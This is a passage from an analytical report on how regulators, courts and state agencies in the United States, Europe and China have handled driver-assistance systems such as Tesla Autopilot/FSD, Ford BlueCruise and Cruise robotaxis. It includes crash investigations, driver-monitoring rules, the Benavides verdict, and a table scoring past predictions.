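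The updates made it easier to close the case, as Tesla's update had in the Williston investigation in 2017. Because Tesla sent them outside the recall system, it did not have to notify owners formally or report how many cars had received them. That may matter little for low-speed bumps in parking lots, but it would matter more for FSD's low-visibility software, where NHTSA has had trouble finding out which cars Tesla has updated.

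In July 2026, NHTSA also closed its unexpected-braking investigation without a recall. It had opened the case in 2022 after drivers complained that their Teslas slowed sharply for no apparent reason. The investigation lasted about four years, most of them under Biden.

### The Texas house crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the brick wall of a house. Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room, died. The driver told police that he had been using driver assistance. Three days later, NHTSA announced a special crash investigation, in which a team studies a single crash in depth. The findings can be used as evidence in a defect case, but the investigation is not a step in the recall process.

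The driver's account soon looked incomplete. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote on 22 June that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy.

The NTSB opened its own inquiry, and its preliminary findings largely supported Tesla. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had switched on FSD, but data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pushing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations.

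This crash shows the risk of forecasting from early headlines. A death, a dramatic video and a driver who blamed the software made it seem that the crash might force a recall. Within a month, the best evidence suggested that the driver's use of the pedals had caused it. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) counts it among 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver assistance in a decade, with deaths in more than a dozen of those crashes. Over the same period, only a few of NHTSA's broader investigations of these systems ended in recalls.

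### Whether politics made a difference

NHTSA still opened cases on Tesla under Trump, including the traffic-violation investigation and an inquiry into the Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened the Cybercab inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first of these cars into commercial service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry would examine how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal standards. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, took this as a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla". Cummings's prediction that the Tesla investigations would all disappear was wrong.

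It is harder to tell whether politics slowed the cases. The preliminary evaluation of FSD in low visibility took 517 days, compared with 299 for the same stage of the Autopilot case, and Trump was president for 422 of the 517. But NHTSA routinely missed its targets long before 2025, and the braking case had been open for more than two years when Trump took office. Tesla's requests for more time caused some of the delay in the traffic-violation case.

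Staffing may also have affected the pace. NHTSA had about 750 employees in February 2025, when Trump was preparing an order to limit hiring and shrink federal agencies. Having fewer investigators would slow cases even if no official intervened on Tesla's behalf. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many people worked on defect investigations before and after the cuts, and whether cases against other carmakers slowed equally.

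The government's effect on the rules is easier to see. NPR (2025) reported that Tesla's executives thought the crash-reporting order made the company's safety record look worse than it was. Trump's transition team recommended scrapping the order, but NHTSA kept it and narrowed it in 2025. Transport Topics' *Duffy Vows to Not Protect Musk in NHTSA Probe of Tesla* reported that Duffy also told senators he would create federal rules for self-driving cars instead of leaving them to the states. The previous October, Musk had called for a federal approval process for such cars. Most of NHTSA's planned rules on vehicle automation were unfinished in July 2026, so the industry was still waiting for most of the changes it wanted.

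Brooks's forecast, that investigations would continue but recalls would become rarer, fits the record best so far. Tesla recalled FSD software twice under Biden, and under Trump NHTSA has closed two of the four cases in the table without a recall. This is thin evidence, because the summoning case was weak on its merits and the low-visibility case is still young. The Autopilot investigation took 851 days to produce a recall, and the low-visibility case will not have been open that long until mid-February 2027.

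Tesla still recalls cars. In August 2026 it recalled nearly 3 million because their doors might be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*). But a door recall is a poor test of political protection, because it matters much less to Tesla than an FSD recall would. Musk said in 2022 that Tesla would be worth "basically zero" if it failed to develop a fully self-driving car, Kindy and Slodysko reported. A recall that restricted where or when FSD works would cost the company far more than one that changed its alerts. Even if Tesla does file a recall, politics may therefore affect how limited a remedy NHTSA accepts.

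## 2017 to 2027: rules on monitoring the driver in the United States, Europe and China

The United States has no standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, although the NTSB has asked for one since 2020. Such a standard would cover every maker's new Level 2 cars, whereas a defect investigation deals with one manufacturer's cars after they are on the road. The European Union now requires all new cars to warn distracted drivers, and China drafted a compulsory Level 2 standard within six months of a fatal crash in 2025.

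### How a car checks on its driver, and how drivers get around it

The older method uses a sensor that measures the slight twisting force, or torque, of hands on the steering wheel. In its hands-on mode, Ford's system first warns the driver after 15 seconds without torque. A driver can avoid the warning by keeping one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or by hanging a weight on the wheel, a trick the IIHS includes in its tests. Drivers also often ignore the instruction to hold the wheel. The NTSB cites a study by Mueller and colleagues in which drivers using torque-monitored systems got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

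The newer method uses a camera aimed at the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, only looking at the windshield zone counts as paying attention. If the driver doesn't look up after the five-second alert, the car adds continuous sound and vibration. Finally it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

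A camera checks attention more directly than a torque sensor, but it has weaknesses too. In the Ford, a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer. The camera also can't detect objects between the driver's eyes and the windshield, so the software can't distinguish looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel from looking at the road. Ford did not design the system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

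A 2024 study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, found that drivers learn the sequence of warnings and use the gaps for other activities.

### What the NTSB asked for

In 2017 the NTSB asked the six carmakers then selling Level 2 systems to limit where the systems work and to improve driver monitoring. In 2020 the board classed Tesla's response on limits as unacceptable. That year, after its Mountain View inquiry, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to write a standard for driver monitoring. The table gives the status of the monitoring recommendations according to the board's 2026 report.

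| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Find a better way than torque to check engagement | Open: acceptable response from five, unacceptable from one |
| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Develop monitoring standards with SAE | Closed: acceptable action, superseded |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that meets those standards in new Level 2 cars | Closed: acceptable action, superseded |
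| H-20-7 | SAE International | Develop the standards with NHTSA | Closed: unacceptable, no response received |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that catches repeated short glances and phone use | Open: awaiting response |

The board's labels can mislead anyone who uses them to score a forecast. The board closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 as "acceptable action" because NHTSA was doing research, although the agency had written no standard and required nothing of carmakers. In July 2025, NHTSA told the board that SAE had shown little interest but that the agency could develop the standards without SAE's help.

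Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017 and received neither of the board's requests that year. It still gave BlueCruise a camera to monitor the driver and restricted hands-free driving to mapped highways, roughly as the board had asked other manufacturers to do. The two crashes in early 2024 therefore involved a design that was better than Autopilot's on both points.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

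At 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E was travelling at almost 75 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70. The driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet. A driver ahead of the Mach-E had seen the Honda in time to swerve around it.

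The camera system's data cover the Ford driver's last five seconds before impact. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2, a total of four seconds on the screen and one on the road. (An earlier passage of the NTSB report puts the road glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, which doesn't match.) Each look at the road was long enough to reset the system's timer. Throughout, the software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

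Ford's system had alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The board estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the long glances that triggered those alerts. His last three looks at the screen each lasted two seconds or less, which is within the limit for a single glance in NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for in-car screens. The danger came from repeated glances, which neither Ford's timer nor a limit on single glances could detect.

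A stricter system might have warned him again, but he had already gone back to the screen after two warnings in half a minute. Better monitoring would have made him more likely to see the Honda, but would not have guaranteed it.

The board could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver, who died, probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per deciliter, nearly four times the Texas limit, and this may have been the reason.

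### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m., BlueCruise was steering another Mach-E hands-free at about 71 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

Investigators estimated that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, against a legal limit of 0.08. They based this on a hospital test taken about three and a half hours later. She had also used cannabis, though the test could not show how recently.

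The camera system recorded that she was looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact, and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object near the top of the wheel. To test whether the software could have missed a phone, investigators had a volunteer sit in an identical car at a Ford site in Michigan and hold a phone in the same place. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the windshield. The board could not examine her phone, so it calls phone use likely but not certain.

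Speed also reduced her chance of stopping. The Elantra would have been in view for about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph. A car that had just swerved out of the lane may have shortened that time further. Ford offers a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without it. Drivers can also set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so even with it on, the car could have approached the stopped vehicles at 65 mph.

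### Ford's reply and NHTSA's investigation

In March 2026 the board asked Ford to improve its camera monitoring so that it warns drivers whose short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alerts drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise use, since drivers can currently disable it, and to restrict speeding, since BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph. It wants the transport department to issue guidelines for all carmakers, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can handle.

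The board also thinks that systems should be designed to keep drivers involved, for example by letting them share the steering, because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. This may help more than better alerts, which come only after the driver's attention has lapsed.

Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated BlueCruise.

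NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation on 25 April 2024, 61 days after the San Antonio crash. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis 267 days later, on 17 January 2025, the last Friday of Biden's term. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) covers an estimated 129,222 cars and lists four frontal crashes, two of them fatal. Investigators also found many complaints that the cruise control had not slowed for stopped or slow traffic. According to them, it does not respond to stationary objects at speeds above 62 mph, while the NTSB put the threshold at 65 mph.

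NHTSA is mainly investigating whether the car's trouble detecting stationary vehicles is a defect, and whether drivers can cope when it misses one. The monitoring camera matters to how drivers cope, but a recall could address the detection problem and leave the camera unchanged. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending in March 2026, the most recent date for which their status is known. Its 18-month target for the engineering analysis passed in July.

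A separate rule, NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, might eventually help in crashes like these. The NTSB believes that it covers stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night. But in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary.

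### The American mandate that missed its deadline

Congress has ordered a rule that could put monitoring cameras in every new car. The infrastructure law of 15 November 2021 gave the transport department three years to require technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must be passive, meaning it works without any action by the driver, such as blowing into a tube. Carmakers could measure alcohol through breath or touch sensors, or infer impairment from the driver's eyes and steering.

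NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but it did not propose a rule, and the deadline passed that November. The law allows up to three more years, until November 2027, if no workable standard is possible. It also requires a report to Congress at least once a year with an expected timeline. NHTSA sent one in December 2024 and the next in February 2026. The second, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), has a section titled "Anticipated Timeline" that gives no date for a rule.

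The agency's main reason is that no product on sale can detect drunkenness both passively and accurately. Accuracy matters because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA writes that a system that was right 99.9% of the time could still make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually. The simplest calculation gives a larger number:

227 billion trips × 0.001 = 227 million mistakes

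Nearly all of these would affect sober drivers, because there were only about 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020, according to an estimate cited in the report. Most of the drivers stopped would be sober even if the system caught every drunk driver.

This is a strong argument against a device that immobilizes the car, but a weaker one against milder responses such as a warning. The NTSB urged NHTSA to deploy existing technology, for instance by rewarding it in the government's safety ratings, instead of waiting for a standard that may be unachievable. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in 2023.

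NHTSA later said in its regulatory agenda that it would finish analyzing the comments by November 2026, but it gave no date for a proposed rule. It had not published one by early December. Congress has not withdrawn the order either. The House voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against blocking its funding, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). A repeal bill was still in committee when CBT News published *Controversial Kill Switch Mandate Lives On*.

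A forecaster in 2021 had good reason to doubt the deadline. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff then fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### Europe's timetable

In 2019, the European Union passed a law requiring a distraction warning system in new car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. The system must work whether or not driver assistance is on. Above 50 km/h (31 mph), it must warn a driver who has looked down for about 3.5 seconds.

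UN Regulation 171 specifically covers Level 2 systems. A United Nations forum that sets common vehicle rules adopted it in March 2024, and it entered into force that September. It requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and to warn a driver who looks away for more than five seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings must escalate and the car must eventually stop. Manufacturers must not mislead drivers about what the system can do, and must report safety problems to the authorities after the car goes on sale. The EU, Britain and Japan use UN vehicle regulations to approve cars, but the United States and China do not.

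The five-second limit is no stricter than Ford's. Europe's advantage is type approval, which lets an authority reject a weak monitoring system before anyone buys the car.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. By Xiaomi's account, the car was driving on its Level 2 highway system at 116 km/h (72 mph) as it approached a stretch where roadworks had closed the lane. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at roughly 97 km/h (60 mph). About eight minutes earlier, it had also prompted the driver to hold the wheel.

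On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, China's industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or test unfinished software on customers. On 17 September it published a draft of a compulsory national standard for Level 2 systems, which would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The ministry planned to apply it to new models from 2027.

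The policy predated the crash, though the crash clearly added urgency. A month earlier, the ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice tightening control of driver-assistance software and updates.

| Rule | Key decision | Applies from | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Law passed in 2019 | July 2024 for new models, July 2026 for all new cars | Planned schedule |
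| UN Regulation 171 | Adopted March 2024 | September 2024 | Planned negotiations |
| Chinese Level 2 standard | Draft published September 2025 | 2027 for new models, under the draft | Existing policy, sped up by a crash |
| US impaired-driving rule | Congress ordered it in November 2021 | No date | Act of Congress; deadline missed |

Europe wrote its rules without waiting for a particular crash, while the United States still has no monitoring standard despite a series of fatal Level 2 crashes since 2016. The difference may be whether officials were already working on a rule. China's ministry could act quickly partly because it was already working on the subject and needed no new law.

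### Safety ratings in place of rules

In the United States, private organizations have done some of what a standard would do. Consumer Reports began rating Level 2 systems in 2023, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) followed in 2024. Both organizations test how well a system monitors the driver and how easily drivers can misuse it. They can change their criteria without the years of procedure that a federal rule requires. The IIHS plans to include features that address risky behavior, such as drunk driving, in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

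The government's own ratings lag behind. A car can earn five stars with no collision-prevention technology at all, Homendy complained.

Euro NCAP, the European ratings program, has the most demanding published test of driver monitoring. A car that aims for a top rating must meet these requirements:

- It must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds.
- It must also warn when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30.
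- Only a two-second look at the road may reset that count.
- It must detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

The second and third requirements cover what the San Antonio driver did. He looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that met the test should have warned him about his repeated glances unless he had at some point watched the road for two full seconds. The fourth requirement covers what the Philadelphia driver was probably doing.

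But ratings only work if manufacturers care about them, because a company can still sell a car that scores badly. The two American organizations also rate some vehicles differently, and neither tests how well cruise control responds to stationary traffic, which Euro NCAP has tested since 2024. The NTSB notes that both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its rivals. But the standard was low, since the IIHS graded 11 of the first 14 systems it tested as poor, including BlueCruise.

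## 2019 to 2026: what courts and state agencies did

People injured in a crash can sue a carmaker without waiting for NHTSA to find a defect, and states can take away the licenses and permits that companies need. Courts and state officials have used these powers against Tesla and Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The fastest action came 22 days after a crash, and the slowest took more than six years.

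### Why Tesla looked likely to keep winning

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court.

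By the time a Miami jury heard the case in 2025, Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California. TimesLIVE's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash* (2023) quoted Ed Walters, who teaches a course on autonomous vehicles at Georgetown Law, calling the first, in April 2023, a "huge win" for the company. That October Tesla won the first American trial over a death linked to Autopilot. CarSifu's *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash* (2023) reported that the company's arguments were "gaining traction". In February 2025 a Florida appeals court stopped the estate of Jeremy Banner, who died in the Delray Beach crash, from seeking punitive damages (damages meant to punish a defendant, not compensate the victim), WUWF (2025) reported.

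Tesla's two wins in two trials were limited evidence about how the next trial would go. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to forecast from a few results, gives Tesla a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75% chance of winning the next trial, so a forecaster with no other information should have allowed a one-in-four chance of a loss.

The facts of the earlier cases were a reason to forecast a higher chance that Tesla would lose the Benavides case. In the fatal-crash trial, Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that Autopilot may not have been on, yet the jury still split 9 to 3, Carrier Management (2023) reported. In the Benavides case, the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* pointed out this difference before the trial and reported that, in a 70-page opinion, the judge had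 let the plaintiffs take their most important defect claims to the jury.

Settlements also make a company's trial record look better than its cases are, because the company can settle the suits it is most likely to lose. Tesla settled some suits, including one over a pedestrian killed by a car using FSD (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*). In the Benavides case, it reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, which suggests that it expected to win or at least to pay less.

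### The verdict and the appeal

The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have had three features: software limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also called Tesla's warnings inadequate. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owes its share:

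$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory but warned that it might not survive an appeal intact. Insurance Journal reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused on 20 February 2026 to set the verdict aside because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

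In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and that the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The Chamber adds that a car built to brake for hazards outside its lane might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. It also says companies may add no safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for lacking others.

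The argument about braking is strong, because NHTSA found in the Williston investigation that none of the carmakers it surveyed had designed emergency braking even for crossing traffic. The argument is weaker for limits on use and better driver monitoring, because the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers for both 19 months before the Key Largo crash. The jury therefore did not need hindsight to see the risk, though the request does not show that such features were standard in 2019.

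The Chamber also relies on the Banner ruling, in which the Florida court reasoned that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The Chamber argues that federal judges applying Florida law must normally follow such a ruling. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, Tesla could remain liable for the crash but avoid paying the $200 million.

The court could also reduce the punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Bloom used the full $129 million, which makes the cap $387 million. The Chamber would use only Tesla's share, and it argues that the US Constitution may require a one-to-one ratio. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome, before interest.

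| Possible outcome | Punitive damages ($ million) | Tesla's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the whole award | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| It limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| It limits them to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| It strikes them out | 0 | 42.57 |
| It rules that Tesla is not liable | 0 | 0 |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited such liability in future cases, but it died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as still pending in August, and no later ruling is publicly known.

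### California's case against two names

On 28 July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) formally accused Tesla of misleading advertising. The DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and it brought a separate case against each of Tesla's licenses. In the dealer case, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) challenges the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had also advertised that a car could check its owner's calendar and drive to the next appointment.

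Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the features needed active supervision. Similar warnings had helped the company in court, but the DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and so did not correct it. The DMV asked for Tesla's license to be suspended or revoked.

An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge's proposed decision of 20 November found both names misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The California DMV had the final say and chose a lighter penalty, which its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer license. A halt in sales was therefore less certain than Transport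 Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* suggested.

Tesla had already renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had avoided the suspension. According to Carscoops (2026), Tesla also discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada. On 13 February, a day before the 60 days ran out, it had sued the DMV to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely. The suit's outcome is not publicly known.

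California therefore got a change that federal officials had not. NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" when it closed its investigation in 2024, but the recall did not change it. But the DMV did not decide whether the software was defective, and its decision did not require Tesla to change how its cars drive or monitor their drivers.

Private plaintiffs have had more trouble with similar complaints. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped a group of Tesla buyers from suing as a class. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges found no proof that every buyer had seen the same statement. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. The DMV did not have to prove which customers had read Tesla's statements, because its accusation concerned what Tesla had published.

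### The Cruise suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw the victim into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The next day Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company showed officials a video that ended at the first stop, without telling them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise said publicly that it had shared the footage promptly.

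On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers commercially and to test without a driver. In the order on commercial service, it gave two grounds:

- The cars were not safe for the public, because the attempt to pull over showed that they "may lack the ability" to respond properly to a crash involving a pedestrian.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving out the second movement.

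The incomplete account probably delayed the suspension, since officials spent ten days without the full video. It also strengthened the case against Cruise. Another driver had knocked someone into the taxi's path and the taxi had braked, so Cruise could reasonably have blamed that driver for what happened up to the first stop. The omission gave the DMV a reason to act that did not depend on how well the software usually performed, and it gave officials less reason to trust Cruise's word that its cars were safe. It is unclear from the order whether the DMV would have suspended the permits over the second movement alone.

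Tesla also withheld evidence in the Benavides case. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher managed to recover them, Electrek reported, and the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. The sanction came in October 2025, two months after the verdict, and did not stop Tesla from selling cars.

### Why withdrawing a permit is faster than forcing a recall

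California requires a company to hold a permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV can suspend a permit immediately, for as long as it considers necessary, if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, the company had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to provide within 21 days. The suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime. To get the permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems.

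NHTSA must prove a defect before it can order anything, and the cars stay on the road in the meantime. It reviewed 956 crashes before closing its Autopilot investigation. The California DMV acted against Cruise, which needed a state permit, after one crash. Tesla needed no such permit for Autopilot because California did not classify the system as autonomous.

| | Cruise's permits | Tesla's California licenses | NHTSA's Autopilot investigation |
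|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 22 days from crash to suspension | 1,237 days from accusation to decision | 851 days from opening to recall |
| When the company gets a hearing | After the suspension | Before any penalty | Before NHTSA can order a recall |
| What could continue meanwhile | Testing with a safety driver | Sales of all Tesla's cars | Sales and use of Autopilot |

The middle column shows that licensing power alone does not let an agency act quickly. The same department handled both California cases, but it could suspend Cruise's permits before a hearing, while the Tesla case had to go through an administrative judge first. The Cruise case was also more urgent, because a Cruise taxi had just dragged someone along a street, while Tesla's advertising had been running for more than a year. Cruise was also easier to stop because it controlled its own fleet, while individual owners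 control millions of Teslas.

Under the faster procedure, a company can lose its business before anyone hears its defense, and a regulator acting on one crash may mistake a rare failure for a general one. After California's suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless taxis nationwide, although the order applied only within the state.

### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast that "California will act against Tesla" could refer to the DMV, the courts or the legislature. A forecast about driverless taxis is just as vague if it names only the state, because the Public Utilities Commission shares authority over them with the DMV (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The forecaster has to name the body, the power it will use and the action that will count. The invented examples below show how much the wording matters.

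| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025, a jury will find Tesla partly liable for a death involving Autopilot | Right |
| By the end of 2025, an appeals court will uphold such a verdict | Wrong |
| By the end of 2025, the DMV will rule that Tesla's advertising broke state law | Right, by 15 days |
| By March 2026, a suspension of Tesla's dealer license will take effect | Wrong |
| By the end of 2023, the DMV will suspend Cruise's driverless permits | Right |
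| By the end of 2023, the DMV will stop Cruise from all testing | Wrong |

The DMV served its original accusations against Tesla in July 2022, but its announcements of 2025 and 2026 dated them to November 2023, perhaps because it had amended them. Counting from the later date makes the case look about 16 months shorter.

Some predictions don't name an action that anyone could check. *Jury's order for Tesla to pay $243 million in Autopilot crash* (Condon and Fischer, 2025) quoted an analyst who said the Benavides verdict would "send shock waves" through the industry. A testable version would name a change, such as another carmaker restricting its Level 2 system to certain roads, and a date by which the company must announce it.

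## How the predictions scored

Officials and companies often attached dates to their predictions about driver assistance, while advocates, experts and journalists mostly described what might happen without giving a deadline. The table groups the main predictions by type and includes NHTSA's targets for its own investigations. An agency may set a target to motivate its staff rather than to forecast, but carmakers and crash victims have little else to help them estimate how long a case will take.

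| Type | Prediction | Made | Deadline | Outcome | Precise enough to score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | NHTSA will release its proposals on automated cars "that summer" | July 2016 | Summer 2016 | Released 20 September | Barely: right only if summer ends at the equinox |
| Official | NHTSA will finish its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in 120 days | August 2021 | 11 December 2021 | Finished 8 June 2022 | Yes: wrong |
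| Official | NHTSA will finish its engineering analysis of Autopilot in 365 days | June 2022 | 8 June 2023 | Closed 25 April 2024 | Yes: wrong |
| Official | NHTSA will finish its preliminary evaluation of FSD in low visibility in eight months | October 2024 | June 2025 | Upgraded 18 March 2026 | Yes: wrong |
| Official | All new cars in the EU will need distraction warnings | 2019 | July 2026 | Rule took effect on time | Yes: right |
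| Company | Some regulators will start approving Teslas that need no attention from the driver | April 2019 | End of 2020 | None did | Yes: wrong |
| Company | FSD will launch in Europe | By mid-2022 | Summer 2022 | First approval April 2026 | Yes: wrong |
| Company | European regulators will approve FSD | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | First approval April 2026 | Yes: wrong |
| Company | The Netherlands will approve FSD | Late 2025 | February 2026 | Approved 10 April | Yes: wrong |
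| Company | The Netherlands will decide on FSD | 20 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Approved 10 April | Yes: right |
| Company | EU-wide approval of FSD is "possible" | 20 March 2026 | Summer 2026 | No vote by early December | Doubtful: "possible" fits either result |
| Legislative | Congress looks likely to pass a self-driving bill | September 2017 | None | Bills lapsed in January 2019 | No |
| Legislative | NHTSA will issue a rule on impaired driving | November 2021 | November 2024 | No proposed rule by December 2026 | Yes: wrong |
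| Expert | A fatal Tesla crash could lead to "reactionary policies" | February 2016 | None | No federal crackdown by 2020 | No |
| Press | NHTSA usually decides on a recall within a year of an upgrade | June 2022 | June 2023 | Autopilot recall in December 2023 | Roughly: wrong by six months |
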